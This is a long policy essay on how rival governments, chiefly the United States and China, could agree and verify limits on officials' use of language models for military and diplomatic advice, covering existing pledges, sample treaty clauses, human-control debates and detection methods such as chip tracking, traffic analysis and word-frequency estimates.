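# Verifying reciprocal limits on governments' use of AI advisers

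## What is being limited, and what has been agreed so far

In arms control, verification is how one state finds out whether another is keeping an agreement. States have used it for limits on missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons. Under a reciprocal limit on AI advisers, two rival governments would restrict how their officials and officers use language models (AI systems that produce text, such as ChatGPT) to plan, assess and give advice. Each side would accept the limit only if the other did, and each would want a way to tell whether the other was complying. No such agreement exists. The United States and China have made a few statements about human control of AI, some jointly and some separately, and these are the nearest thing to a starting point.

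### Advisory use

Suppose two warships collide in disputed waters and one of the governments wants options by evening. An officer on its planning staff gives a language model the day's intelligence reports and asks for five courses of action, each with the other side's likely reply. The officer drops two, rewrites a third and sends a four-page paper to superiors. An aide cuts it to half a page and carries it to the leader, who asks a couple of questions and picks an option. People made every decision in this chain, but the model produced the options and the estimates of how the rival would respond, and the leader may not know that.

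The limits considered here apply to advisory use, in which a language model drafts, summarises, assesses, plans or recommends for officials who keep the formal decision. Most of this is staff work, the analysis, drafting and option-writing that officials and officers do before a leader decides. Advisory use includes much routine office work, such as shortening a diplomatic cable, but also ranking targets for a commander's approval. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists several military advantages of AI. Of these, intelligence analysis, decision support and targeting recommendations are advisory uses, but autonomous manoeuvre is not.

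Much of the diplomatic language about military AI concerns machines that act. The Arms Control Association, a Washington policy group, sets out the usual distinctions in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). Under a definition the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, a weapon has a human "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorise its targets. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but need not approve each attack, and a fully automated weapon needs no human at all. The nuclear extreme is automated launch, in which a system would fire without a human order. These categories don't cover the collision at sea, where nobody has handed any authority to a machine. A state could give up every autonomous weapon and require a president's order to launch its missiles, but still let models write the papers the president reads before giving that order.

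### How far the two governments already use such models

American officials have been fairly open about this. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, announced Thunderforge, a project to bring AI into military planning and wargaming, beginning with the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Thunderforge is close to the example of the planning staff. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website meant to give some three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial language models. The first was Google's Gemini, for everyday tasks such as research and formatting documents.

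The clearest official Chinese text concerns civilian administration. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission issued guidelines for the use of large models in government departments. The guidelines include office work and decision support among the listed uses and assign the models an auxiliary role. China's official papers on military AI focus more on risks and principles. For instance, a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes contains a warning about "the deepening of strategic miscalculation", but this does not show which AI tools, if any, Chinese planning staffs use.

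The American record is therefore the fuller one, though this may reflect how much each government publishes rather than how much each uses the technology. Access is also a poor guide to influence. Three million people may be able to log in, and an outsider still cannot tell from this whether a model wrote the options in any particular crisis. (Outsiders have other ways of learning about undisclosed use, with limits of their own.)

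### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In the first agreed text, from November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The text covers only that decision and does not address how the person responsible reaches it.

American policy goes a little further. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association, and the Trump administration repeated the point about informing and executing in May 2026. "Informing" is the only word in these pledges that relates to advice. It requires a human to take part in the informing, as the officer in the example plainly did, but it does not exclude a model. The pledge is also not an agreement with China, which asked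 in its white paper of November 2025 that humans "take the ultimate responsibility" and that weapons systems stay under human control. The same phrase about informing appears in a 2024 declaration from an international summit on military AI in South Korea. The United States endorsed that declaration, but China did not.

Formal talks on AI risk between the US and Chinese governments lapsed after 2024. The two sides agreed to resume them when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and held the first session that September during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days and produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

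ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official announcements together, and they match almost clause for clause. The White House wrote of "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council wrote of AI. Washington said the next exchange would take place "by November", and Beijing said "in November". The difference in vocabulary looks harmless here because both governments evidently meant the same technology. It would matter in a binding limit, because a state could argue that an ordinary office model was not "super intelligence" and so fell outside the text.

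Each government also published material that the other did not. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), reported that Xi used the White House talks to call for joint work against the misuse of AI and insisted that it "must be kept under human control". These were Xi's remarks, not agreed terms. Both governments agreed on the incident channel, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to tell the other. If the channel has value, it is as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces uncertainty without limiting capability. Lonergan classes the September package the same way and notes that it has no enforcement or verification mechanism.

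Expectations were a little higher for the next meeting, in Shenzhen. According to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent gave the fullest account so far of what they had agreed about military AI, in a television interview reported by Reuters and carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

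Bessent described the understanding in three different ways. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision, however small, while the other two cover only major ones. The third applies to the moment of launch, so SI could produce the entire plan as long as a person gave the order. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved".

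The Chinese account is even less detailed. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions or operations, and it presents the sentence on AI as Xi's proposal, with no reply from Trump. The military understanding therefore rests on one American official's spoken summary, and a Chinese official accused of breaching it could fairly ask which words the accuser meant. The omission does not show that Bessent misdescribed the conversation, because readouts leave out a great deal.

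On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had yet explained how the understanding would work in practice. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but a binding limit seems unlikely to come of it. The two leaders appear far apart on regulation, judging by Euronews' headline from Shenzhen, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

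### Why these pledges leave advice alone

None of these texts would restrict the planning staff's use of AI in the collision at sea. The 2024 statement would not be breached, because no nuclear weapon is involved, and if one were, the leader would still be deciding. The September arrangements contain no rule that a planning staff could break. The staff would easily comply with any of Bessent's three versions, since humans are involved from the first prompt to the final order. Even a leader who put every military question to a model and followed its answer each time would be a human involved in the decision, and both governments could truthfully say they had kept their word.

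Phrases like "human judgment firmly in command" could reasonably be read as ruling this practice out in spirit, since such a leader is arguably not really in control. But compliance would then depend on how far the leader deferred to a piece of advice, which the leader may not know and no foreign government can observe. Neither government has defined the wording, either. Russia has objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear meaning in international law.

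The pledges cover who makes the decision, but neither government has promised the other to limit what its staff may ask a model to write. Agreement has gone furthest on nuclear operations, yet even there, the Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that there were no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines on how states may use AI tools. It also found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the human-control principle into practice.

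### What verifying a limit would involve

If the two governments agreed to limit their use of AI advisers, each would have to show that it was complying and would want to check the other. In *AI Verification* (2026), Ben Harack, a researcher affiliated with Oxford's AI governance programme, calls the party showing compliance the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier. Under a reciprocal limit, each state is both. This restrains what either will ask for, because if American inspectors gain access to sites in Beijing, Chinese inspectors will gain comparable access in Washington.

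Harack notes that a parent can usually see whether a child has brushed its teeth, whereas information about how a nuclear-armed state behaves may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. Harack considers AI closer to the second case, because the industry is vast and almost everyone in it has reasons to withhold information. Companies fear for their trade secrets, and states fear that a rival will find weaknesses in their military systems. Harack still thinks verification is possible, largely because new techniques let a Prover demonstrate facts about a computation without revealing the data in it. An office preparing war plans would be a hard test of these techniques, because its data are among the most sensitive a state has.

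A Verifier can gather evidence by unilateral or cooperative means. It can use satellites, intercepted communications, published documents and human sources unilaterally, without the Prover's help. Cooperative means depend on the Prover's consent, and include declarations, inspections and monitoring equipment on the Prover's machines. Arms control has generally needed both, because a state that relies on cooperation alone sees only what the other side has chosen to show it.

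Cooperation normally starts with a declaration. Here each state would list the computers and AI services that its staffs use for the work in question and open them to agreed checks. Anything on the list is a declared system, and anything in use but left off it is an undeclared system. Nuclear inspectors have long distinguished between correctness, which is whether what the state declared is true, and completeness, which is whether it declared everything it should have. Checks on what a state has declared can miss what it left out, as happened in Iraq. Before 1991 international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the site they were visiting.

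Completeness is the harder question because it requires showing that something is absent. To establish that a staff uses a forbidden model, one authentic log or one reliable witness will do. To establish that no staff uses one, the Verifier would have to account for every place where a model could be. A little arithmetic shows how badly sampling serves this purpose. Say that a government has *N* offices, that *k* of them hold an undeclared system, and that inspectors visit *n* at random and always recognise a violation when they see one. Their chance of finding at least one is roughly

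1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

If inspectors visited 100 of 1,000 offices, they would have about an 88 per cent chance of catching a practice that had spread to 20 offices. If only one office had the system, they would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

This is tolerable for many weapons, because one hidden missile changes little and a militarily useful number would be easier to find. But with advice, the only use of a model that matters may be in a single planning cell close to the leader. The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that inspectors know *N*. For a language model, *N* has no obvious upper bound, because the places to search could include offices, laptops in officials' homes and accounts with commercial services abroad.

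## Writing a limit whose breach could be observed

How many places a Verifier must search depends partly on how the limit is worded. If the limit bans language models on ten listed computers, the Verifier can search those ten, but a ban on AI-written advice leaves it no particular place to look, because officials can write advice anywhere. Drafters can therefore ask what would happen if a state broke each proposed sentence, who could notice, and whether staff who obeyed it would produce the same signs.

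### The drafter's choices

A limit can cover named people, named offices, or a task wherever someone performs it. Naming offices is easiest where a government has published how it makes decisions, as India has for nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes India's political council, which alone can authorise use, and its executive council, which supplies inputs. A clause on nuclear advice in India could name the executive council.

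Even the umbrella term "nuclear command, control and communications" can mean different things in Washington and Beijing. In American usage, it includes the infrastructure for planning and decision-making. In China, Su and colleagues report, it refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, though their source for this is a US Air Force research institute. If both states banned language models from systems described only by this term, the ban would cover an American planning office but might not cover its Chinese counterpart. An annex listing the offices covered on each side would avoid this problem.

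The drafter also has to choose which task to limit. After the collision at sea, an analyst might use an AI to warn that the rival's destroyers had left port, assess why, write options for a response and recommend one. A limit could apply to any of these four tasks and leave the others free. But the planning officer who asked for five courses of action, each with the other side's likely reply, got options and an assessment in the same answer. To check a ban on option-writing alone, someone would have to read the request and the AI's answer, because the computer, the software and the user are the same whether or not the AI is writing options.

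The term "AI" is too broad to specify which models a limit covers. Militaries have used rule-based AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand, in nuclear command since the Cold War, for jobs such as missile guidance (Saltini, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, 2025). A ban on all AI there could put a state in breach on the day it took effect. "Language model" is narrower, but both sides would still have to define it the same way. American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security found that they needed parallel glossaries, one from each team, to understand each other (Brookings, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, 2024). A drafter could avoid defining these terms by listing the software that an office may use and forbidding all other software.

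The limit could apply all the time or only in a declared crisis. A crisis rule is less burdensome because staffs could use models freely at other times. But the governments would have to agree on what triggers it, and a government trying to calm things down after a collision may not want to declare a crisis.

The last choice is whether to forbid a use or require a human step, such as a review by a named officer. Under a prohibition, the Verifier has to confirm that the use did not happen. A required step is easier to verify because the Prover must produce something, usually a record, and a missing record is itself a breach. This advantage holds only if the record shows that a person did more than sign.

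### Where advice enters nuclear command

Nuclear command is a good test case for these choices because American doctrine divides it into five functions, which Shanahan (2025) sets out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Force management means assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces. Planning means writing and revising plans for using the weapons. Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and circulating information about forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making covers assessment, review and consultation on whether to use the weapons. Force direction means carrying out the leader's decisions, including any order to stop.

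Advice enters mainly through planning, situation monitoring and decision-making. A model that suggests a maintenance schedule also gives advice, as part of force management, but few negotiators would put much effort into it. Little is left to advise on by the stage of force direction. The existing pledges are clearest about force direction and the leader's choice just before it.

A rule that applies only during a crisis would not cover earlier planning. Staffs write nuclear plans well ahead of time, so a model could help draw up a set of options in March without breaking a rule that took effect with a crisis in June. Situation monitoring is a different problem, because much of the information comes from outside the nuclear system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, according to Shanahan, a retired general of that service, and many more non-nuclear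 networks and sensors feed into them or could. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but considered indirect use through neighbouring systems almost certain.

### Five sample clauses

The illustrative clauses in this table run roughly from the narrowest limit to the widest. No government has proposed them in these words.

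| Clause | What a breach would look like | Who could see it | Lawful activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch clause: "No AI system may order the use of a nuclear weapon." | A system able to issue a valid launch order without a human command | Its engineers and operators; outsiders perhaps only after a launch | Computers that format, relay or authenticate an order from a person |
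| Signature clause: "A named officer must check each nuclear option against its sources, and sign it, before it goes to the head of state." | An option with no signature, or a signature with no check behind it | Record-keepers can see a missing signature; perhaps only the officer knows about a missing check | A careful review and a careless one end in the same signature |
| Listed-machines clause: "No language model may run on, or connect to, the computers listed in the annex." | A model, or a link to a model service, on a listed computer | System administrators, and inspectors with access to the machine | From outside the building, staff using a model on an unlisted computer next door |
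| Crisis clause: "In a declared crisis, military planning staffs may not use a language model to write or rank options." | Requests for options, and replies, dated after the declaration | The officers involved and whoever runs the model service | Translation with the same model; options that a model wrote before the declaration |
| Total ban: "No language model may contribute to any advice to the head of state." | A model's wording or ideas anywhere in the chain of drafts | Possibly one aide, possibly nobody who knows where the paper will end up | Almost any briefing, since a finished paper rarely shows how its authors wrote it |

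A narrow clause can be harder to check than a broad one. Of the five clauses, the launch clause is closest to what governments have already promised, but an automatic launch mode could sit unused in software for years without outsiders knowing. Saltini concludes that even if every recognised nuclear power declared that humans would have the final say, there would be no simple way to verify those declarations. The listed-machines clause covers far more activity, but a breach is more definite because an inspector can sit at a listed machine and look for the software.

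The total ban comes closest to addressing the worry about AI advisers, but its breach is the hardest to see. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, observe that states have rarely even negotiated over limits on AI in decisions to go to war. They attribute this partly to the secrecy of national security deliberations and to states' likely reluctance to accept restrictions on their internal decision-making. The same secrecy would hamper a Verifier, because the people who could see a breach are among those a government would least want a foreign inspector to question.

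### The dispute over "human control"

The signature clause is meant to make human control an event that leaves a record, but governments disagree about what human control is. Su and colleagues found that states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons generally treat the ability to intervene as the measure of control, but leave the details to context or to each state's discretion. Britain says human involvement will vary with the capability, the environment and the context of use. The United States largely avoids the word "control" for conventional weapons and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", while promising a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons. Russia objects even to discussing the "forms and degrees of human involvement".

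A 2024 UN report listed what states think a human operator must be able to do, including exercise judgement, limit the system's tasks and targets, and interrupt or deactivate it. An inspector could test an off switch but would struggle to test judgement. An off switch is also irrelevant for a chatbot on a planning staff, because the chatbot does nothing until an officer types a question. Su and colleagues note that no state has fully spelled out which actions are "critical to informing" nuclear decisions. The phrase could cover every intelligence summary or only the final briefing.

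Two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have tried to narrow the gap, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same language to justify different levels of autonomy. Jiang writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that working out what the phrase means in practice will take more research on actual military uses. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should have authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Sisson's rule is easier to apply because it concerns a single act, but like the launch clause, it does not cover advice.

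### When the human only ratifies

An agreed definition would not be enough if people can sign off on decisions and still do whatever the machine suggests. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that AI systems that only give advice carry this risk. Their main example is Israel's reported use of AI to generate bombing targets in Gaza, which the magazines +972 and Local Call investigated. Officers had to approve or reject each target. According to the magazines' anonymous sources, automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and officers felt their superiors judged them by volume. One source said reviewers often served as a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male.

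Amoroso and colleagues offer several explanations. People tend to defer to a machine's recommendation even when they have evidence against it, a habit called automation bias. They also anchor on a first suggestion, so their later judgements stay close to it. Officers have a career reason to defer as well, because they take the blame personally if they override the system and turn out to be wrong, but can blame the system if they accept a bad recommendation. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that in American practice it is already far too late by the time an AI prompts a person to approve or veto a strike.

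The Gaza evidence comes from unnamed sources and concerns rapid targeting, which differs considerably from a decision that a president has a week to make. Erskine and Miller nevertheless expect similar deference in decisions to go to war, and fear that language models will make it worse because users mistake fluent text for reasoning. They admit that their forecast of AI in the war room is speculative, but it matters to a Verifier, who can tolerate less undetected use if leaders defer to a model more readily.

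A drafter could strengthen the signature clause by requiring officers to write their own assessment before opening the model's, and by setting a minimum time for the review. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve a hundred recommendations in about 33 minutes. With a ten-minute minimum, the same work would take nearly 17 hours, and a log showing that it took 33 minutes would be evidence of a breach. However, an officer could meet the minimum by leaving a file open without reading it. A ten-minute rule would also be hard to accept for nuclear warning, where a missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch.

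Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, would give up on prescribing human steps and limit the risk instead. They borrow the idea from the regulation of nuclear power stations, where an authority can set a safety result and let the operator decide how to reach it. Their suggested limit is an accidental launch risk below one in 10 million per year. To estimate the risk, analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a model inventing a missile threat, and work out how likely every safeguard is to fail. In symbols,

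annual risk = Σᵢ λᵢ × *f*ᵢ₁ × *f*ᵢ₂ × …

where λᵢ is how often starting event *i* happens in a year, and each *f* is the chance that the next safeguard fails once the earlier ones have failed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model invents a threat once in ten years, automatic cross-checks miss one such error in 1,000 and officers miss one in 100 of the rest. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million a year, which is ten times the proposed limit. If automation bias leads the officers to miss one in ten, the risk is a hundred times the limit.

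Saltini and Pan argue that prescriptive rules are extremely difficult to verify for something as intangible as AI, and they are probably right. But their alternative would be even harder for a rival to check. A Verifier would need the design of the other side's command system and a credible estimate of how often its officers miss errors. The method also requires a definite accident to count, which bad advice about a naval collision does not provide. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence.

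### Advice that passes through people

Ordinary office software is the most common hard case. Many American officers were using chatbots informally even before the Pentagon arranged to supply them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group. An officer who lets a word processor finish a sentence in a briefing for the president, or a secretary who accepts its suggested summary, has technically broken the total ban. A state could not honestly promise that this never happens, but it could promise to remove the feature from particular computers. The listed-machines clause therefore bans the software from those computers rather than regulating how people use it. The drafter should also settle whether a state is responsible for an officer who uses a private account against orders.

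Suppose an aide asks a model for options on a personal phone, reads the answer and types a version of it into a clean government computer. The file history on that computer shows a person typing, with no sign that the advice came from a model. The listed-machines clause does not prohibit this. The total ban does, but the evidence of the breach is on the phone, with the company that runs the model and in the aide's memory.

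When AI output passes through several summaries, a limit on AI advice may be breached with nobody to blame. For example, an intelligence agency might use a model to condense 300 reports into ten pages. An analyst then writes two pages from the ten, and a national security adviser takes one sentence from the two. Shanahan warns that output from models used for non-nuclear purposes can reach nuclear planning in this way, "sometimes without explicit attribution". The adviser could then sign a false statement that no AI contributed to the advice, believing it to be true.

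One remedy is to stop counting after a set number of steps, so that the rule covers only text that a model produced directly for the leader's briefing. This is workable, but a state would know exactly how many times to rewrite a paper to avoid the rule. Another is to require that the label stay with the text. Shanahan wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure of any generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and a treaty could require the same of both sides. But labels get lost even when nobody is cheating. If each of five people in a chain passes the label on nine times out of ten, it reaches the leader only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A paper without a label could therefore be the work of people, or of a model whose label was lost.

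### What easier checking costs

Su and colleagues suggest that states unwilling to give up a capability might agree to limit behaviour instead. They cite the US–Soviet agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities. Ships and aircraft manoeuvre in view of the other side's crews, but a planning staff works in private, so a limit on its behaviour has to be tied to something that an inspector could examine.

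A limit is easiest to check when it applies to specific offices and machines, because inspectors can locate them. Listing them narrows the search but leaves out whatever happens elsewhere. Banning a model's presence, rather than certain uses of it, means inspectors don't have to read secret requests and replies, but the staff then loses translation and formatting as well as help with writing options. A permanent rule avoids arguments about when a crisis began and covers plans made in peacetime, but it burdens the staff most because they have to work without the tools all year. Required records give the Verifier something to request, though they are weak evidence that anyone thought hard about the advice. A rule based on purpose, like those in the biological and chemical weapons treaties, would also cover the aide's phone, but a Verifier would have to find out why the aide wanted the answer.

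A drafter who cared only about checking might therefore write: "Neither side shall install a language model on any computer in the planning offices listed in the annex, or connect one to it, at any time." Inspectors with access to those offices would know what to look for. However, an officer could still consult a model on a computer outside those offices and bring the answer back on paper without breaching the limit.

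## What can be learned without the other state's cooperation

A clause that bans language models from listed computers gives inspectors something to look for, but a government may want information before it asks for inspections or after the other side has refused them. It then has only unilateral methods, which researchers have mostly studied for other purposes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five such methods: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The paper assesses them as ways to find secret data centres and unauthorised training runs. Advisory use is inference, which needs far less hardware than training a large model.

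### Chips and electricity

Take a planning staff of 500 people who each send a model 40 requests a day and get answers of 1,500 tokens. (A token is a word or part of one, so each answer runs to roughly 1,100 words.) Over an eight-hour day:

500 × 40 × 1,500 = 30,000,000 tokens

30,000,000 ÷ 28,800 seconds ≈ 1,040 tokens a second

A hospital in Japan runs a system of about this size. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito et al., 2026) describes a server that Hokkaido University Hospital moved onto its closed internal network in September 2026. The server has eight Nvidia H200 chips and runs Kimi K2.6, a model of about a trillion parameters that its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, lets anyone download. In a test with 16 short requests running at once, it produced 908 tokens a second. At that speed, the planning staff would typically have about 18 requests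 in progress, so two such servers would be enough.

Two companies have published figures for other models. Lambda, which rents out AI servers, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on newer B200 chips with longer requests. Red Hat, a software company, reported its results for gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller open model from OpenAI, on the industry benchmark MLPerf.

| Model | Server (eight chips) | Output tokens per second | Servers the staff would need |
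|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | H200 | 908 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | B200 | 912 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | H200 | 24,103 | 1, at about 4% of its capacity |
| gpt-oss-120b | B200 | 71,588 | 1, at about 1.5% of its capacity |

The first two figures are not ceilings, since the testers ran only 16 and 32 requests at a time.

Some of the example's assumptions are low. A model that reasons at length before answering might write ten times as many tokens, which would take 12 of the hospital's servers. Long documents also slow a model down, and intelligence reports can be long. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) found in *You don't need long context* that Kimi K2.6 produced 5.6 times fewer tokens a second on the same chips when set up for requests of up to 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000. If the staff used such long requests all day and a crisis pushed demand to five times the average, they would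 need 33 servers, or 264 chips, at the hospital's rate. This figure is rough because it combines measurements from two different set-ups.

Even 264 chips is far below what most verification proposals are built to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for thousands of high-end chips running for several months and deliberately leaves out smaller activity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a hidden facility must be for outsiders to miss it, measuring size in H100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H200. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.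 The paper also cites a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below.

Electricity records are little better at this scale, because millions of ordinary businesses draw as much power as the container. The hospital's eight chips drew about 2.3 kilowatts under load, so the chips in two servers would use about as much as two electric kettles. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller loads. To notice the two servers by their power use, agencies would have to detect loads about 2,000 times smaller than that limit.

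A treaty could set its threshold much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would monitor clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s, the lowest threshold among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. The planning staff's two servers hold 16 chips, so they would be roughly at the threshold, and a staff that managed with one server would be below it. A planning cell of five people close to the leader would need only about ten tokens a second. Belcak and colleagues ran several open models on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia computer that fits on a desk.

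Outsiders might be able to trace a state's AI chips even if they can't find the data centre that houses them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips from the factory, partly because secret data centres may be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues add that even classified programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten, public research has traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. With a gap that large, sixteen missing chips would go unnoticed. Wasil and colleagues also note that a state could avoid customs checks by using older chips or making its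 own.

Spending is no easier to notice. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* puts the cost at about 30 cents per million tokens at the prices the largest cloud companies pay, apparently counting both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. If the model reads eight tokens for each one it writes, as in that test, the whole staff's use costs about $80 a day. Financial intelligence works by flagging large or unusual payments, so it would be unlikely to pick this up.

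Even a server purchase record that named the planning staff would prove little, since the staff could use the same server to translate documents or sort satellite photographs. The files for Kimi K2.6 take up 595 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive, so an officer could remove the model and leave the server in place. Hardware is a useful sign of large-scale training, but for advisory use it shows at most that a state could run a model, which the United States and China obviously can.

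### Encrypted traffic

A staff without its own server would have to send its requests to someone else's. Encryption hides the text of the requests and answers, but usually not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. Chatbots tend to send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, which gives the packets a recognisable pattern. An eavesdropper between the user and the service can therefore learn something without breaking the encryption.

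In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues asked each of ten models 60 questions, 100 times each, and recorded only the timing, size and direction of the packets. A classifier trained on labelled examples identified the right model 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It also sorted the questions into six types, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7 per cent accuracy, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a test closer to an intelligence agency's interests, in which classifiers looked for conversations on one sensitive topic among general traffic. For most of the models, they separated the two almost perfectly.

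A verifier would face harder conditions than Pouryousef and colleagues did. They used small open models on their own equipment, and every recording came from one of the ten models the classifier already knew. They also assumed the eavesdropper could tell where each exchange began and ended. If a ministry sends all its staff's traffic through one encrypted link, hundreds of exchanges overlap and the eavesdropper has to separate them first. None of the study's six question types involved writing military options. A request to summarize a rival's fleet movements would also produce much the same traffic as a request to summarize a new leave policy.

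Chatbot traffic alone would be evidence of a breach under a total ban, but not under most of the sample clauses. The Pentagon openly offers its staff chatbots, so evidence that someone in a defence building had used one would reveal nothing new. Under the listed-machines clause, the Verifier would have to show that the traffic came from a listed computer, which is difficult to do by monitoring a cable outside the building.

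An isolated network removes even this evidence. The Japanese hospital keeps patients' data inside its own network, so it put the model there too, and the requests never leave. Governments isolate their classified networks for similar reasons. To see the traffic, a foreign agency would need a device or program inside the network, which is riskier espionage than watching a cable. Outsiders are therefore least likely to see the most sensitive requests. A state worried about eavesdroppers could move its other requests to an isolated network as well, which would require the one or two servers in the calculation above.

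### Signs in the writing

A foreign government can read what the other one publishes, and models have favourite words. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used this to estimate how much of various collections of text a model had written or heavily edited. The method treats a collection as a blend of two kinds of writing:

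observed text = (1 − α) × human text + α × model text

Researchers measure how often each word appears in text known to be written by people and in text known to be written by a model. They then find the share of model-written text that best explains the word counts in the collection being studied. The method does not identify which documents a model helped to write.

Liang and colleagues analysed 15,919 press releases published by United Nations country teams between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimated that the share of AI-written text rose from 3.1 per cent in early 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, to 13.7 per cent by the third quarter of 2024. In corporate press releases it reached about 24 per cent. The method also wrongly detects some AI writing in text from before ChatGPT, about 1.5 per cent in complaints to a US consumer agency and 2 to 3 per cent in corporate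 press releases. If a foreign ministry's statements scored 3 per cent, the true figure could easily be zero. At 14 per cent, it would be hard to doubt that the people drafting its press releases use models.

More recent estimates for scientific papers are much higher. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compared earlier studies and concluded that around 10 per cent of papers from 2024, perhaps slightly more, showed signs of LLM use. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) gives 89 per cent for biomedical papers at the end of 2025. Some of the difference is real growth, but the studies also differ in method and in the fields they cover. Both figures are shares of papers, not of text. In the biomedical study, the rate for single paragraphs was lower, at 68 per cent in discussion sections and 32 per cent in methods sections.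 If official writing changes in the same way, a briefing that sounds like a chatbot will be no more suspicious than any other.

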